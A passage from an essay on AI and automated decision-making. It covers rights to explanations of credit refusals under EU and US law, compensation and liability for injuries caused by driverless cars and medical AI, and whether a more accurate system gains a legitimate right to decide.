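A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that normally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the ruling binds other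 national courts facing a similar issue.

CK's experience also shows how slowly these rights can be enforced. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency owed her an explanation, or at least a proper account of why it couldn't give one. The city authority responsible for enforcing that judgment decided the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. More than five years after the judgment, judges were still settling what she was entitled to.

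### Article 86 and the changes under way

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions that a person really makes with help from AI. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to fill that gap. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The right doesn't cover mammography software or driverless cars, which the Act regulates through product safety law, so it would not help the woman at the screening clinic or the pedestrian's family.

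The EU has postponed much of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those duties will now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services.

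It is not settled whether the delay also covers Article 86. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the delay as applying to obligations on high-risk systems. Those obligations are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so on that reading the right has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also in Chapter III, and a bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until that rule applies. The first reading seems more natural, since a person can ask how a decision was reached whether or not the system's maker has finished its paperwork. A cautious bank would start preparing now to answer requests.

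The dispute may not matter much for consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws were due to apply from November 20, 2026, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. This includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review. The date matters more for people applying for jobs or public benefits.

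In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The new text would state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to automate refusals, but they would still have to offer human review when they relied on the contract exception. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported in June that Parliament and the member states had not begun negotiating over this package and that it would take much longer than the AI amendments. The present Article 22 applies unless they agree to replace it.

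### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make important decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

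California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in important decisions, including lending. From January 1, 2027, these businesses must give people notice beforehand, explain on request how the system used their data, and often let them opt out. In many cases, a business can offer an appeal to a human with power to change the decision instead of an opt-out. The rules might do little for the van buyer, however, because the underlying privacy law exempts most personal data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law.

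Colorado's new law should help him more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI leads a bank to deny a loan, the bank must show the customer all the data it used and give him a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules extending the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

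### The same refusal under American and EU law

Suppose the van is for the man's own use, and the bank's model refuses him without any human involvement. His file shows debt payments of 900 a month, in dollars or euros, but 350 of that is for the loan he paid off last year, so he really pays 550. The model would have approved him at 600 or less.

In most of the United States, he would get a letter within 30 days. It would say that the bank had refused his application and give reasons such as "obligations in relation to income" and "length of residence", or tell him how to ask for them. It would name the federal agency that enforces the Act against this bank and state that the law forbids discrimination. If the bank used a credit report, he would also get the name of the company that supplied it, his credit score if the bank relied on one, and notice that he can see the report and dispute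 it.

The bank doesn't have to mention the 900 in its letter, or tell him that 600 would have been low enough. If he orders the report and finds the old loan on it, he can ask the credit reporting company to investigate, which usually takes up to 30 days. The bank doesn't then have to reconsider him, so he would probably have to apply again. If the mistake is only in the bank's own records, the credit report won't show it and he may never find it. In Colorado, he should be able to see it starting in January.

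In the EU, the bank would have to tell him that it had refused him after automated processing and that he could ask for a human assessment. If he asked for his data and an explanation, he might receive something like this:

> We used your income, your monthly debt payments of €900 and the time you have lived at your address. Your debt payments counted most against you. If they had been €600 or less, we would have approved your loan.

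He would see immediately that the figure was wrong. He could have it corrected, put his case to an employee and ask for a new decision. But he has to know to ask. The bank normally has a month to answer a request for data, or up to three if it is complicated, and the seller may not hold the van that long.

| | Most US states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Principal factors, automatically or on request | How the bank used his data, on request |
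| The data behind the refusal | His credit report, if the bank used one | All his personal data, on request |
| What would have changed the result | Not required | One accepted way to explain the decision |
| Human review | Not required | On request |
| Proof that the bank's standard is sensible | Not required | Not generally required |

Neither letter would help him if it gave the wrong reasons, so before launch the bank should take a sample of letters, improve the factor each one names, and check that the model's score rises.

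## What is owed to people the system injures

Medicine and driving, unlike credit, don't require anyone to explain an individual decision to the person it affects, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or a woman whose mammogram got a low score. Regulators allow a device or a vehicle into use largely on evidence about many cases, such as a trial or a crash record, and the individual's claim comes afterwards, through liability law. In these two fields, premise 3 of the argument for deployment therefore depends heavily on the remedies available to people once the system has hurt them.

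### Paying the people a useful risk injures

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that we may expose people to a dangerous but useful activity only if we compensate those it injures. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses his left arm when a piece falls off a passing plane. Ten million people like Jeb live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten victims. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the loss of an arm. The people who benefit from flying could pay that to each victim, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and the victims nothing more:

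after an injury: 10 × $500,000 = $5 million

in advance: 10,000,000 × $0.50 = $5 million

Each person can expect 50 cents either way. An ex ante contractualist, who looks only at people's prospects, therefore seems to have no reason to prefer paying the victims, and would prefer a dollar in advance to either. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his money. An ex post contractualist can say that Jeb's complaint is about his arm, so only a payment that makes up for the arm answers it. The ex post view is therefore less strict than it first seemed, because an activity that injures people can be allowed if the victims get enough compensation.

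People under the flight paths might still want the insurance, because money does more for someone who has lost an arm. Endörfer replies that a bigger advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. But giving that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, to avoid paying $5 million to ten. He argues that contractualists can't object to the total if each contributor's share is small. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would offer such a deal, so an ex ante contractualist can probably defend paying the victims in most real cases.

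Alm (2008), *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation*, doubts that a contractualist theory like Scanlon's can explain any duty to compensate, because it cannot accommodate the idea that what we owe should be proportional to the harm we did. But one can accept Endörfer's conclusion about Jeb without accepting contractualism.

Endörfer uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, by which full compensation leaves a person no worse off than if the other party had not acted. With a driverless fleet, who has lost something depends on which act counts. Suppose the 20 people whom the town's fleet would kill each year each lost a leg instead. If the act is the switch to driverless cars, only the five newly harmed people, whom nobody can identify, have lost anything. If the act is the collision, all 20 have. The collision seems the better choice, because human drivers would have injured the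 other 15 too, and paying them nothing would deprive many of them of compensation they could have claimed from a careless driver.

### What money cannot put right

Endörfer accepts that no payment can compensate the dead. A widow can receive money for her own grief and lost income, but this does not resolve her husband's complaint. His death may be justified because the alternative would kill more people. Endörfer compares this to letting ambulances run red lights, which we accept if it saves two lives for each one it takes, but not for delivering cold medicine. A fleet that only made taxis cheaper while causing some extra deaths would fail this test, however generously the company treated the families.

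Compensation also doesn't excuse unfair treatment. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people aim a revolver with five rounds in its six chambers at someone's legs, pull the trigger and compensate the victim in full. The victims could reject this rule because of how it allows others to treat them, even if they ended up no worse off. Suppose that retraining the cars that fail to detect wheelchair users would cost $15 million and compensating the expected victims would cost $10 million, so the company compensates them and leaves the cars unchanged. Wheelchair users would still have a serious complaint, because the company left them in danger to save money.

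### One crash under three kinds of law

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. Kropka describes in *“Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits* how the taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled out of traffic. A sober human driver would almost certainly have got out to look before moving the car.

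Suppose something similar happens in a town where the driverless fleet injures 80% fewer people than human drivers did. One of its cars hits a man in a collision it could not have avoided, and stops. It then pulls over to the kerb with him underneath, and he loses a leg. His losses come to $2 million.

Negligence law asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If the court compares the car with a careful driver, the man should win easily. But because he is suing a company, the court may instead ask whether the company was careful. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises fellow lawyers for injured people to concentrate on the company's conduct, such as inadequate testing or a failure to act on earlier incidents. If the company had tested thousands of situations that can follow a crash but never thought of this one, it might persuade the court that it had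 been careful enough, and the man would get nothing.

A product liability claim depends on whether the car was defective rather than on how careful the company was. In California, Cowan explains, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. An ordinary consumer would not expect a car to drive off with a person underneath it, so the man has a good case on the first test. He could win or lose on the second, depending on how the cost of a safer design compares with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the fleet has 5,000 cars, and a sensor under each would prevent one $2 million injury a year. If the sensors cost $200 per car each year, or $1 million in total, leaving them out looks like a defect. If they cost $600 per car, or $3 million, the company can argue that it made a reasonable choice.

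Opacity makes this comparison harder, because nobody can point to the part of the network that treated the road as clear, and retraining it to fix this mistake might cause others. But in California, once the victim shows that the design caused his injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A no-fault fund would make both inquiries unnecessary. Congress created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for it, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. Under a similar fund for driverless cars, the man would only have to show that the car had injured him.

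But he might get less than $2 million from a fund. Congress set the vaccine fund's payment for a death at $250,000 and capped payments for pain and suffering at the same amount. A fund can weaken companies' incentive to make their cars safer, unless it charges them more when their cars hurt more people. It can also pay the man without anyone finding out why the car moved.

A real collision shows what a fund adds. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a Santa Monica school zone, according to federal investigators' preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026). *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (McGraw Hill, 2026) reports Waymo's defence that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, while a model estimates that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14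 mph.

If Waymo is right, a claim for negligence or a defect might well fail. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) mentions children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A no-fault fund would pay for the child's injuries either way. Such a fund fits Endörfer's argument better than negligence law does, because Jeb's claim doesn't depend on anybody having made a mistake.

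### Whether a good record should be a defence

The company could tell the man who lost his leg that its cars prevent four injuries for every one they cause. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument for some medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The Court barred most state-law claims over the design of devices that had passed the most demanding federal review. It reasoned that regulators weigh the patients a device helps against those it harms, while a jury sees only the patient who was harmed. Most medical AI doesn't get this protection because it is cleared as substantially equivalent to existing devices, and the Court had allowed claims over devices cleared that way in 1996.

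The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed something similar for driverless cars in 2017. He argued that if testing showed a car was at least twice as safe as human drivers, its maker should be considered to have met its duty to design the driving software safely. He would still hold the maker liable for malfunctions. It's unclear whether the man's crash would count as one. The car did something absurd, but the network may have been working exactly as its training had shaped it.

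The case against a general defence seems stronger to me. A surgeon with the lowest death rate in the hospital still has to pay if she operates on the wrong knee. A system with a good average can also have a flaw that the company could have fixed cheaply. And the defence would leave some injured people worse off than before the switch, because they could have sued a careless human driver.

A safer fleet also injures fewer people, so its operator would owe less compensation. If the average injury crash cost $100,000, paying for every one would cost about 7 cents a mile at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 38 cents at the human rate of 3.77. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, concludes that willingness to pay is an easy test of a company's confidence, and proposes requiring operators to accept full liability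 whenever their software is driving.

Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor warned in 2012 that strict liability could make smaller companies uninsurable and delay cars that would save lives. Changing Lanes answers that people made the same prediction in 1993 about features such as adaptive cruise control, and were wrong. Small companies may also find a predictable bill easier to insure than the chance of a huge jury award. But human drivers usually pay only when they are at fault, so driverless fleets that had to pay for every injury would bear a cost their human competitors avoid, and some safer trips might not happen. Spreading the cost through a fund that also covers human drivers would avoid this.

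A good record should still matter, because it can show that a design was a sensible compromise, for instance if pulling over after a crash prevents more injuries than it causes. It is also a reason not to punish the company with extra damages. Neither point justifies making the man bear the cost of his leg injury.

### The rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU is about to make claims over software much easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must normally prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but several rules help with opaque systems:

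- If the claim is plausible, the court can make the company disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. A system's opacity alone does not establish this defence, because engineers can discover a defect without being able to explain it. Even if they can't say why the car moved, they could have tested one with a dummy underneath and observed what it did.

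The man who lost his leg would therefore have a strong case in the EU if the car was new enough. The woman with the missed tumour would have a weaker one. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, which might help her, but even good screening software misses some cancers, so a single miss is hardly an obvious malfunction. She would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her some harm. If the hospital's software was on the market before December 9, the 1985 directive applies. The van buyer has no claim under either directive, because a refused loan is not an injury or damage to property.

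In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures, with a reduction if they were partly to blame. The insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer. An injured person would have to show that the car caused the injury, but any argument about the software would be between the insurer and the manufacturer. This seems a sensible way to handle opaque systems, because injured people are compensated even if the companies never find out why the car caused the accident.

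In the United States, an injured person's legal options vary by state and can depend on whether they have an account with the company. Cowan notes that Waymo's terms require customers to use private arbitration, while a pedestrian without an account can sue in court. In July 2026 a California appeal court enforced similar terms against Gino Wilkins, who was hurt while riding in a Cruise taxi. The court thought the warnings were clear enough, though LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026) reports that the terms ran to about 31 screens on a phone, with the arbitration clause starting on the twelfth.

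Other suits show that several parties can contribute to one injury. In *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (Noosha, 2025), the cyclist Jenifer Hanki sues Waymo for negligence and a defective product, among other claims, after a passenger in one of its cars opened a door into her path. According to Futurism, she alleges that the car had stopped illegally in a bike lane and failed to warn the passenger that she was coming.

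The largest recent verdict concerned a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a stop sign in Florida at about 60 mph, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Changing Lanes reports that the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss* reports that Tesla then settled two California suits over Autopilot, and describes the company's record in such cases as mixed.

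### Doctors who follow or override the software

A doctor generally remains responsible for her own decisions when she uses AI, and negligence law compares her with a reasonably careful doctor. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this standard protects doctors who stick to standard treatment. If the software correctly recommends something unusual and the doctor ignores it, the patient may be worse off but have no claim. If she follows unusual advice and the patient is harmed, she may be liable. So she is safest using the software to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value.

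Jurors may not be so conservative. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in invented cases. Participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted the software's advice to give standard treatment than towards those who rejected it. But they showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment.

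Overriding a warning looks legally riskier. Michael Bernstein and colleagues found in 2025 that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed something the software had flagged than against one who missed it without software. Suppose the software flags 30 healthy women for each cancer that a radiologist would otherwise miss. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit over the missed cancer may recall all 31 women. Telling the jurors how often the software was wrong weakened its effect on their verdicts, so a hospital should keep good records of false alarms.

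The radiologist who cleared the woman's scan agreed with the software, which had rated it low risk. To win against him, she would have to show that a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. She might do better to challenge the hospital's decision to use only one reader. The hospital could cite the MASAI trial in its defence, but this would help much less if it had bought a different product from the one tested.

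### The worry that nobody is responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they can predict and control. The makers of a learning system can't predict everything it will do, and the system itself can't be responsible, so it may seem that nobody is. Cowan adds that fault is also hard to assign in practice, because in a driverless crash it may lie in a mixture of hardware, software, remote staff and company policy.

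This needn't prevent anyone from paying. The law has long made a person who keeps a tiger pay if it mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was sound. The company whose car ran over the man could not foresee that crash, but it chose to put the cars on the road, earned money from them and could estimate how many people they would injure. If it thinks a sensor supplier was at fault, it can pay the man and then try to recover the money from the supplier.

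Blame is harder to assign. John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016, where people want to punish someone for a death that a robot caused but can find nobody who deserves it. They may then punish whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because the human absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was clearly careless, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. A radiologist who checks accurate software's readings of hundreds of scans a day could end up in much the same position.

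Sometimes nobody deserves blame, as when a careful driver has an unexpected heart attack at the wheel. Even then, a robotaxi company can answer for a crash by handing over its recordings and looking honestly for the cause. Cruise reached a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million with the woman its taxi dragged, a sum Changing Lanes calls trivial for a business that had already lost more than $10 billion. The newsletter attributes Cruise's failure to its lack of candour with California's regulator after the crash.

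## Whether being better gives a right to decide

A company can compensate everyone its driverless cars injure and still have no good answer for a resident who asks what gave it the right to put them on her street. Its crash record shows that the cars are safer than human drivers, but that doesn't answer her question. Some legal writers think the question is misplaced. In their view, people are entitled to a good decision, regardless of who or what makes it.

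### The Better Decision Argument

Many governments disagree, at least on paper. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. Some proposals would let people appeal a machine's decision to a human reviewer or opt out of machine decisions, while others would bar machines from making certain decisions.

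Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asked what could justify such a right when governments use machine learning to hand out benefits and punishments. In one of his examples, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman seeking federal housing assistance, and the mistake stood until one conscientious person looked into it. In a contrasting example, the city of Flint, Michigan, had a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city returned in 2018 to human judgement, which was right far less often.

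Huq considers several possible grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects them all. He argues that accuracy doesn't support the right, because even criminal courts promise only a process with an acceptable rate of error, and machines often make fewer mistakes at the tasks they can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. People may also want to take part in decisions about themselves, but he thinks this wish is a weak ground for a new right if the law ignores it in similar situations and nobody seriously objects.

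Huq takes the wider dangers more seriously. Automation makes it easier for a government to use its power, and it favours organisations that already have the most data. He doubts that individuals could fix these problems by each demanding a human decision-maker. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that doesn't rely on flawed data and that respects due process, privacy and equality.

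The legal scholar Cary Coglianese defends Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He cites Huq's point that a human decision can be more humiliating than a machine's, since a welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a stranger who judges her in minutes and may dislike her. Coglianese adds that eBay's automated system for settling disputes seems to please customers so much that those who use it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. He expects that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right.

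Both writers stress that officials are hard to understand too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that software usually replaces the rules, files and appeals of an institution, such as a lender or benefits agency, rather than one person's judgement. They cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons because the people in them are inscrutable and prone to bias. Software can remove these protections. In one automated assessment for home care, a form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A caseworker free to use her judgement would have taken the amputation into account.

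Huq can accept this, because he counts due process as part of a good decision. A more serious gap in his argument seems to be that he only compares two ways for a government to make decisions it already has the authority to make. A software company that built a better program for awarding housing assistance couldn't start awarding the assistance itself. Huq concedes in a footnote that he has no complete theory of what makes a state legitimate, so he can't fully answer someone who thinks a state's authority depends on letting people take part.

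### Deciding without knowing what is better

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that both camps overlook uncertainty about what a decision-maker ought to do. (Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.) Critics of opaque machines want each decision explained by the reasons that actually produced it. Cox thinks a conscientious human judge often can't give such an explanation either.

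In her example, a security researcher called Turner sees an empty driverless car speeding out of control towards a crowded junction. She hacks it, and it swerves right, missing the crowd but hitting a cyclist called Primo, who sues. The judge thinks two views of the law each have a 50% chance of being correct. On one, saving the crowd is a complete defence. On the other, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving other people. Both views imply that ruling for the wrong reasons would be a serious error.

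If a judge finds two views equally likely to be right, an opinion that adopts either one has a 50% chance of being right. An opinion that admits the judge couldn't decide and had to pick has no chance, because that isn't a valid reason under either view. So a judge who is trying to do the right thing will write a confident opinion and leave out how he chose it. This argument is a good reply to people who demand complete candour from machines, but it applies only to hard cases. A loan officer who refuses everyone with debts above a published limit can give the full reason for each refusal.

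Cox then criticises the defenders of machines for assuming that we know what "better" means. Engineers usually have to give a machine its objective in advance, and if they are unsure what it should be, they tend to pick one. She argues that this is irrational because it can favour an option that is worse on some views and better on none, and because it ignores how much is at stake.

The town's fleet illustrates both problems. Earlier, the company had two versions of its software that would each lead to 20 deaths a year, but one doubled the risk to cyclists. Suppose the company is 60% sure that only the total matters and 40% sure that it is wrong to endanger people who were safe. If it adopts the more likely view, it may release either version. Yet the version that doesn't double the risk to cyclists is no worse on the first view and clearly better on the second.

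Now suppose the cyclist-friendly version causes a few extra minor injuries. If only the total matters, choosing it is a small mistake, say of size 1. If endangering the cyclists is wrong, choosing the other version is a mistake of size 10. The expected size of the mistake is:

cyclist-friendly version: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

other version: 0.4 × 10 = 4

The company should choose the cyclist-friendly version, although the view it finds likelier favours the other one. (Philosophers disagree about whether we can compare the size of mistakes across moral views like this.)

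Engineers could build this kind of weighing into a system, and some AI researchers already want machines that remain unsure of their own goals. Human organisations also fix their policies in advance. Cox accepts that the real choice is whether to settle a hard question once for all cases or leave it open for each one. She has no answer that covers everything, but she thinks a general rule is probably right for cars, which have no time to deliberate, while courts may exist partly to work through hard cases.

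A bank's loan officers already followed a policy, so little is lost when a model applies the same policy more accurately. But a bank that calls its model "better" without saying what it does better, or for whom, hasn't made a Better Decision Argument.

### Authority as a service

The strongest philosophical support for giving power to whoever decides best comes from Joseph Raz's 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. Raz held that the normal way to justify authority over someone is to show that he will act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following the authority than by deciding for himself. Those reasons include his duties to others as well as his own interests. Raz made an exception for cases where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

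This view suits opaque systems well, because following an authority means not reopening the question each time. Suppose a doctor's own yes-or-no diagnoses are right 80% of the time and the software's are right 90% of the time, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she will still be right 80% of the time. She benefits only if she defers when she disagrees, and to do that she needs evidence of the software's record rather than an explanation.

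A diagnosis therefore passes Raz's test easily. A patient wants to live and to avoid needless treatment, and she will do better at both if she acts on the more accurate result. But a good record at finding tumours doesn't show that the software can determine whether she should have a mastectomy. That choice depends partly on how she feels about her body and about risk, and Raz's exception seems to protect choices of this sort.

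The loan is different because the model serves the bank's reasons. It may deserve authority over the loan officer, whose job is to lend the bank's money wisely. It has no authority over the man who wants a van, but the bank doesn't need any, because it is only declining to lend to him, not telling him what to do. The bank's right to decline comes from owning the money and obeying the law, and a more accurate model doesn't strengthen that right. Raz's test would matter if a program told the man what he could afford and was usually right. He might be wise to listen, though many people would say that what he does with his money is up to him.

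In driving, the test gives different results for different people. A passenger reaches her destination more safely by letting the car drive. Drivers have a duty not to kill anyone, and most would fulfil it better by letting the car drive too, so Raz's view could even support a law requiring them to do so. But the car exposes the pedestrian to danger without directing him, and we can't use a theory about when people should follow directives to decide when a company may expose someone to danger.

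### Why an expert is not automatically in charge

The philosopher David Estlund put the main objection in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who knows the right answer still needs a further argument to show that they are entitled to impose it.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives a similar example. You are an excellent investor, and you care about a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky bets. You would manage your friend's money better than they do, but that doesn't entitle you to manage it.

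A defender of Raz can say that this is one of the matters people should decide for themselves. That seems right, but then the good record isn't enough to give a right to decide. Somebody must first determine which decisions belong to the person affected, and no test of accuracy can answer that question.

Estlund thinks that someone can have authority over people who haven't agreed to it. In one of his cases, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. He would be wrong to refuse her authority, so he is bound as if he had accepted it. The car company might say that a resident would be just as wrong to refuse a fleet that saves 80 lives a year, but the town has time to vote on who should be in charge, unlike the passengers in the wreckage.

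### What legitimacy is and what people mistake for it

Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds it, how they use it and what they use it for. On their account, legitimacy concerns who holds it. Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail because Smith holds the office. A man called Joe may not, even though he might be the better judge of who will abscond.

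They find that writers on automated decisions often don't address who has the right to decide. Some call a system illegitimate because it is inaccurate, inefficient or unfair, or because the officials using it lack expertise. These are good complaints, but they are mostly about how people use power, and they suggest that anybody who fixed these problems would earn the right to decide.

Other writers treat legitimacy as a matter of what the public believes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) does this deliberately, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that the power is rightful. Public belief matters in practice because people resist systems they don't accept. Abiri points to social media companies, which gave far more people a chance to speak and still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge of what everyone sees. But the public can be mistaken.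 Stone and Mittelstadt note that Volkswagen and Enron looked like upstanding companies until their misconduct came out, and that people tend to stop questioning a system once they use it every day.

Flint's pipe model shows that being better does not by itself give a right to decide. The model was accurate, but residents rejected it, and the elected city government was entitled to listen to them. Its decision was probably legitimate, even though it chose a worse option.

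Conversely, an illegitimate authority can sometimes act rightly. Stone and Mittelstadt describe apartheid South Africa as a plainly illegitimate regime that could still rightly enforce its laws against murder. Similarly, if a company had launched the town's fleet without permission and deaths had fallen by 80 a year, the council might be right to leave the cars running while it decided what to do. The drop in deaths would justify that, but it wouldn't make the launch legitimate or give the company a right to stay.

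An institution that changes how it makes decisions doesn't always need new authority. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a lender already entitled to make loans may not need new permission to use a model. They are concerned with cases where power grows or passes to someone else. When courts adopted COMPAS, for instance, the company that made it gained an influence over people's liberty that only the state had held before.

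### Consent, public reason and democratic approval

Consent is the obvious way to give a private company power over someone, but it has to be informed, and the person needs a reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated systems often fail both conditions, because people don't know that an organisation is using one, can't understand it, or have nowhere else to go. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face a system they never really agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works best when the stakes are low.

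Another approach relies on Rawls's idea of public reason, which Maclure and Da Silva disagreed about in medicine. Rawls meant it mainly for the basic structure of society, such as equal political rights. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle the details of a particular system. Reasonable people will disagree, for example, about how many harmless defendants a court should detain to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reason may work better within a profession whose members share many beliefs.

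Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic approval, which gives citizens equal influence when they can't agree. Voters don't need to understand neural networks. Parliaments authorize insurers, set their capital requirements and forbid discrimination, but let them calculate the premiums. A legislature could likewise decide who may run a driverless fleet and under what limits, and let engineers handle the technical work. Real democracies don't give citizens fully equal influence, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that approval from an imperfect democracy gives only some legitimacy.

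It can also be unclear whose approval counts. In August 2023 a California state commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. Both the state and the city could claim to speak for voters, because the state represents more of the people who might use the cars and the city represents the residents who bore most of the risk.

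A vote doesn't guarantee fairness either. In the town, the 900,000 other residents could outvote the 100,000 cyclists. The council would then have the right to approve the fleet, but the cyclists could still object to how it used that right.

### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar argues that people who govern others through algorithms owe them an explanation. As Abiri describes his view, the explanation must let a reasonable person tell whether those in power are governing legitimately. Lazar thinks they owe it to the political community as a whole, so it goes well beyond the reason the van buyer wants from his bank.

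A hospital that uses an opaque system can still meet much of this demand. Even if nobody can say why a network scored one mammogram as low risk, somebody chose the product, decided which scans would get a second reader and set the cut-off. The hospital can explain those choices, name who made them and say who has the power to reverse them. If it can't, the problem is the hospital's management, which a more interpretable model won't fix.

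Abiri suggests that an organisation that can't explain each decision should publish stable principles for the system, write short letters in plain language when a lot is at stake, and give people a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. These measures help the public judge whether somebody holds power rightfully, but they can't create the right to hold it. A company that took over a town's buses without permission would still have no right to run them, even if it could explain its timetable perfectly.

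### A patient, a borrower and a pedestrian

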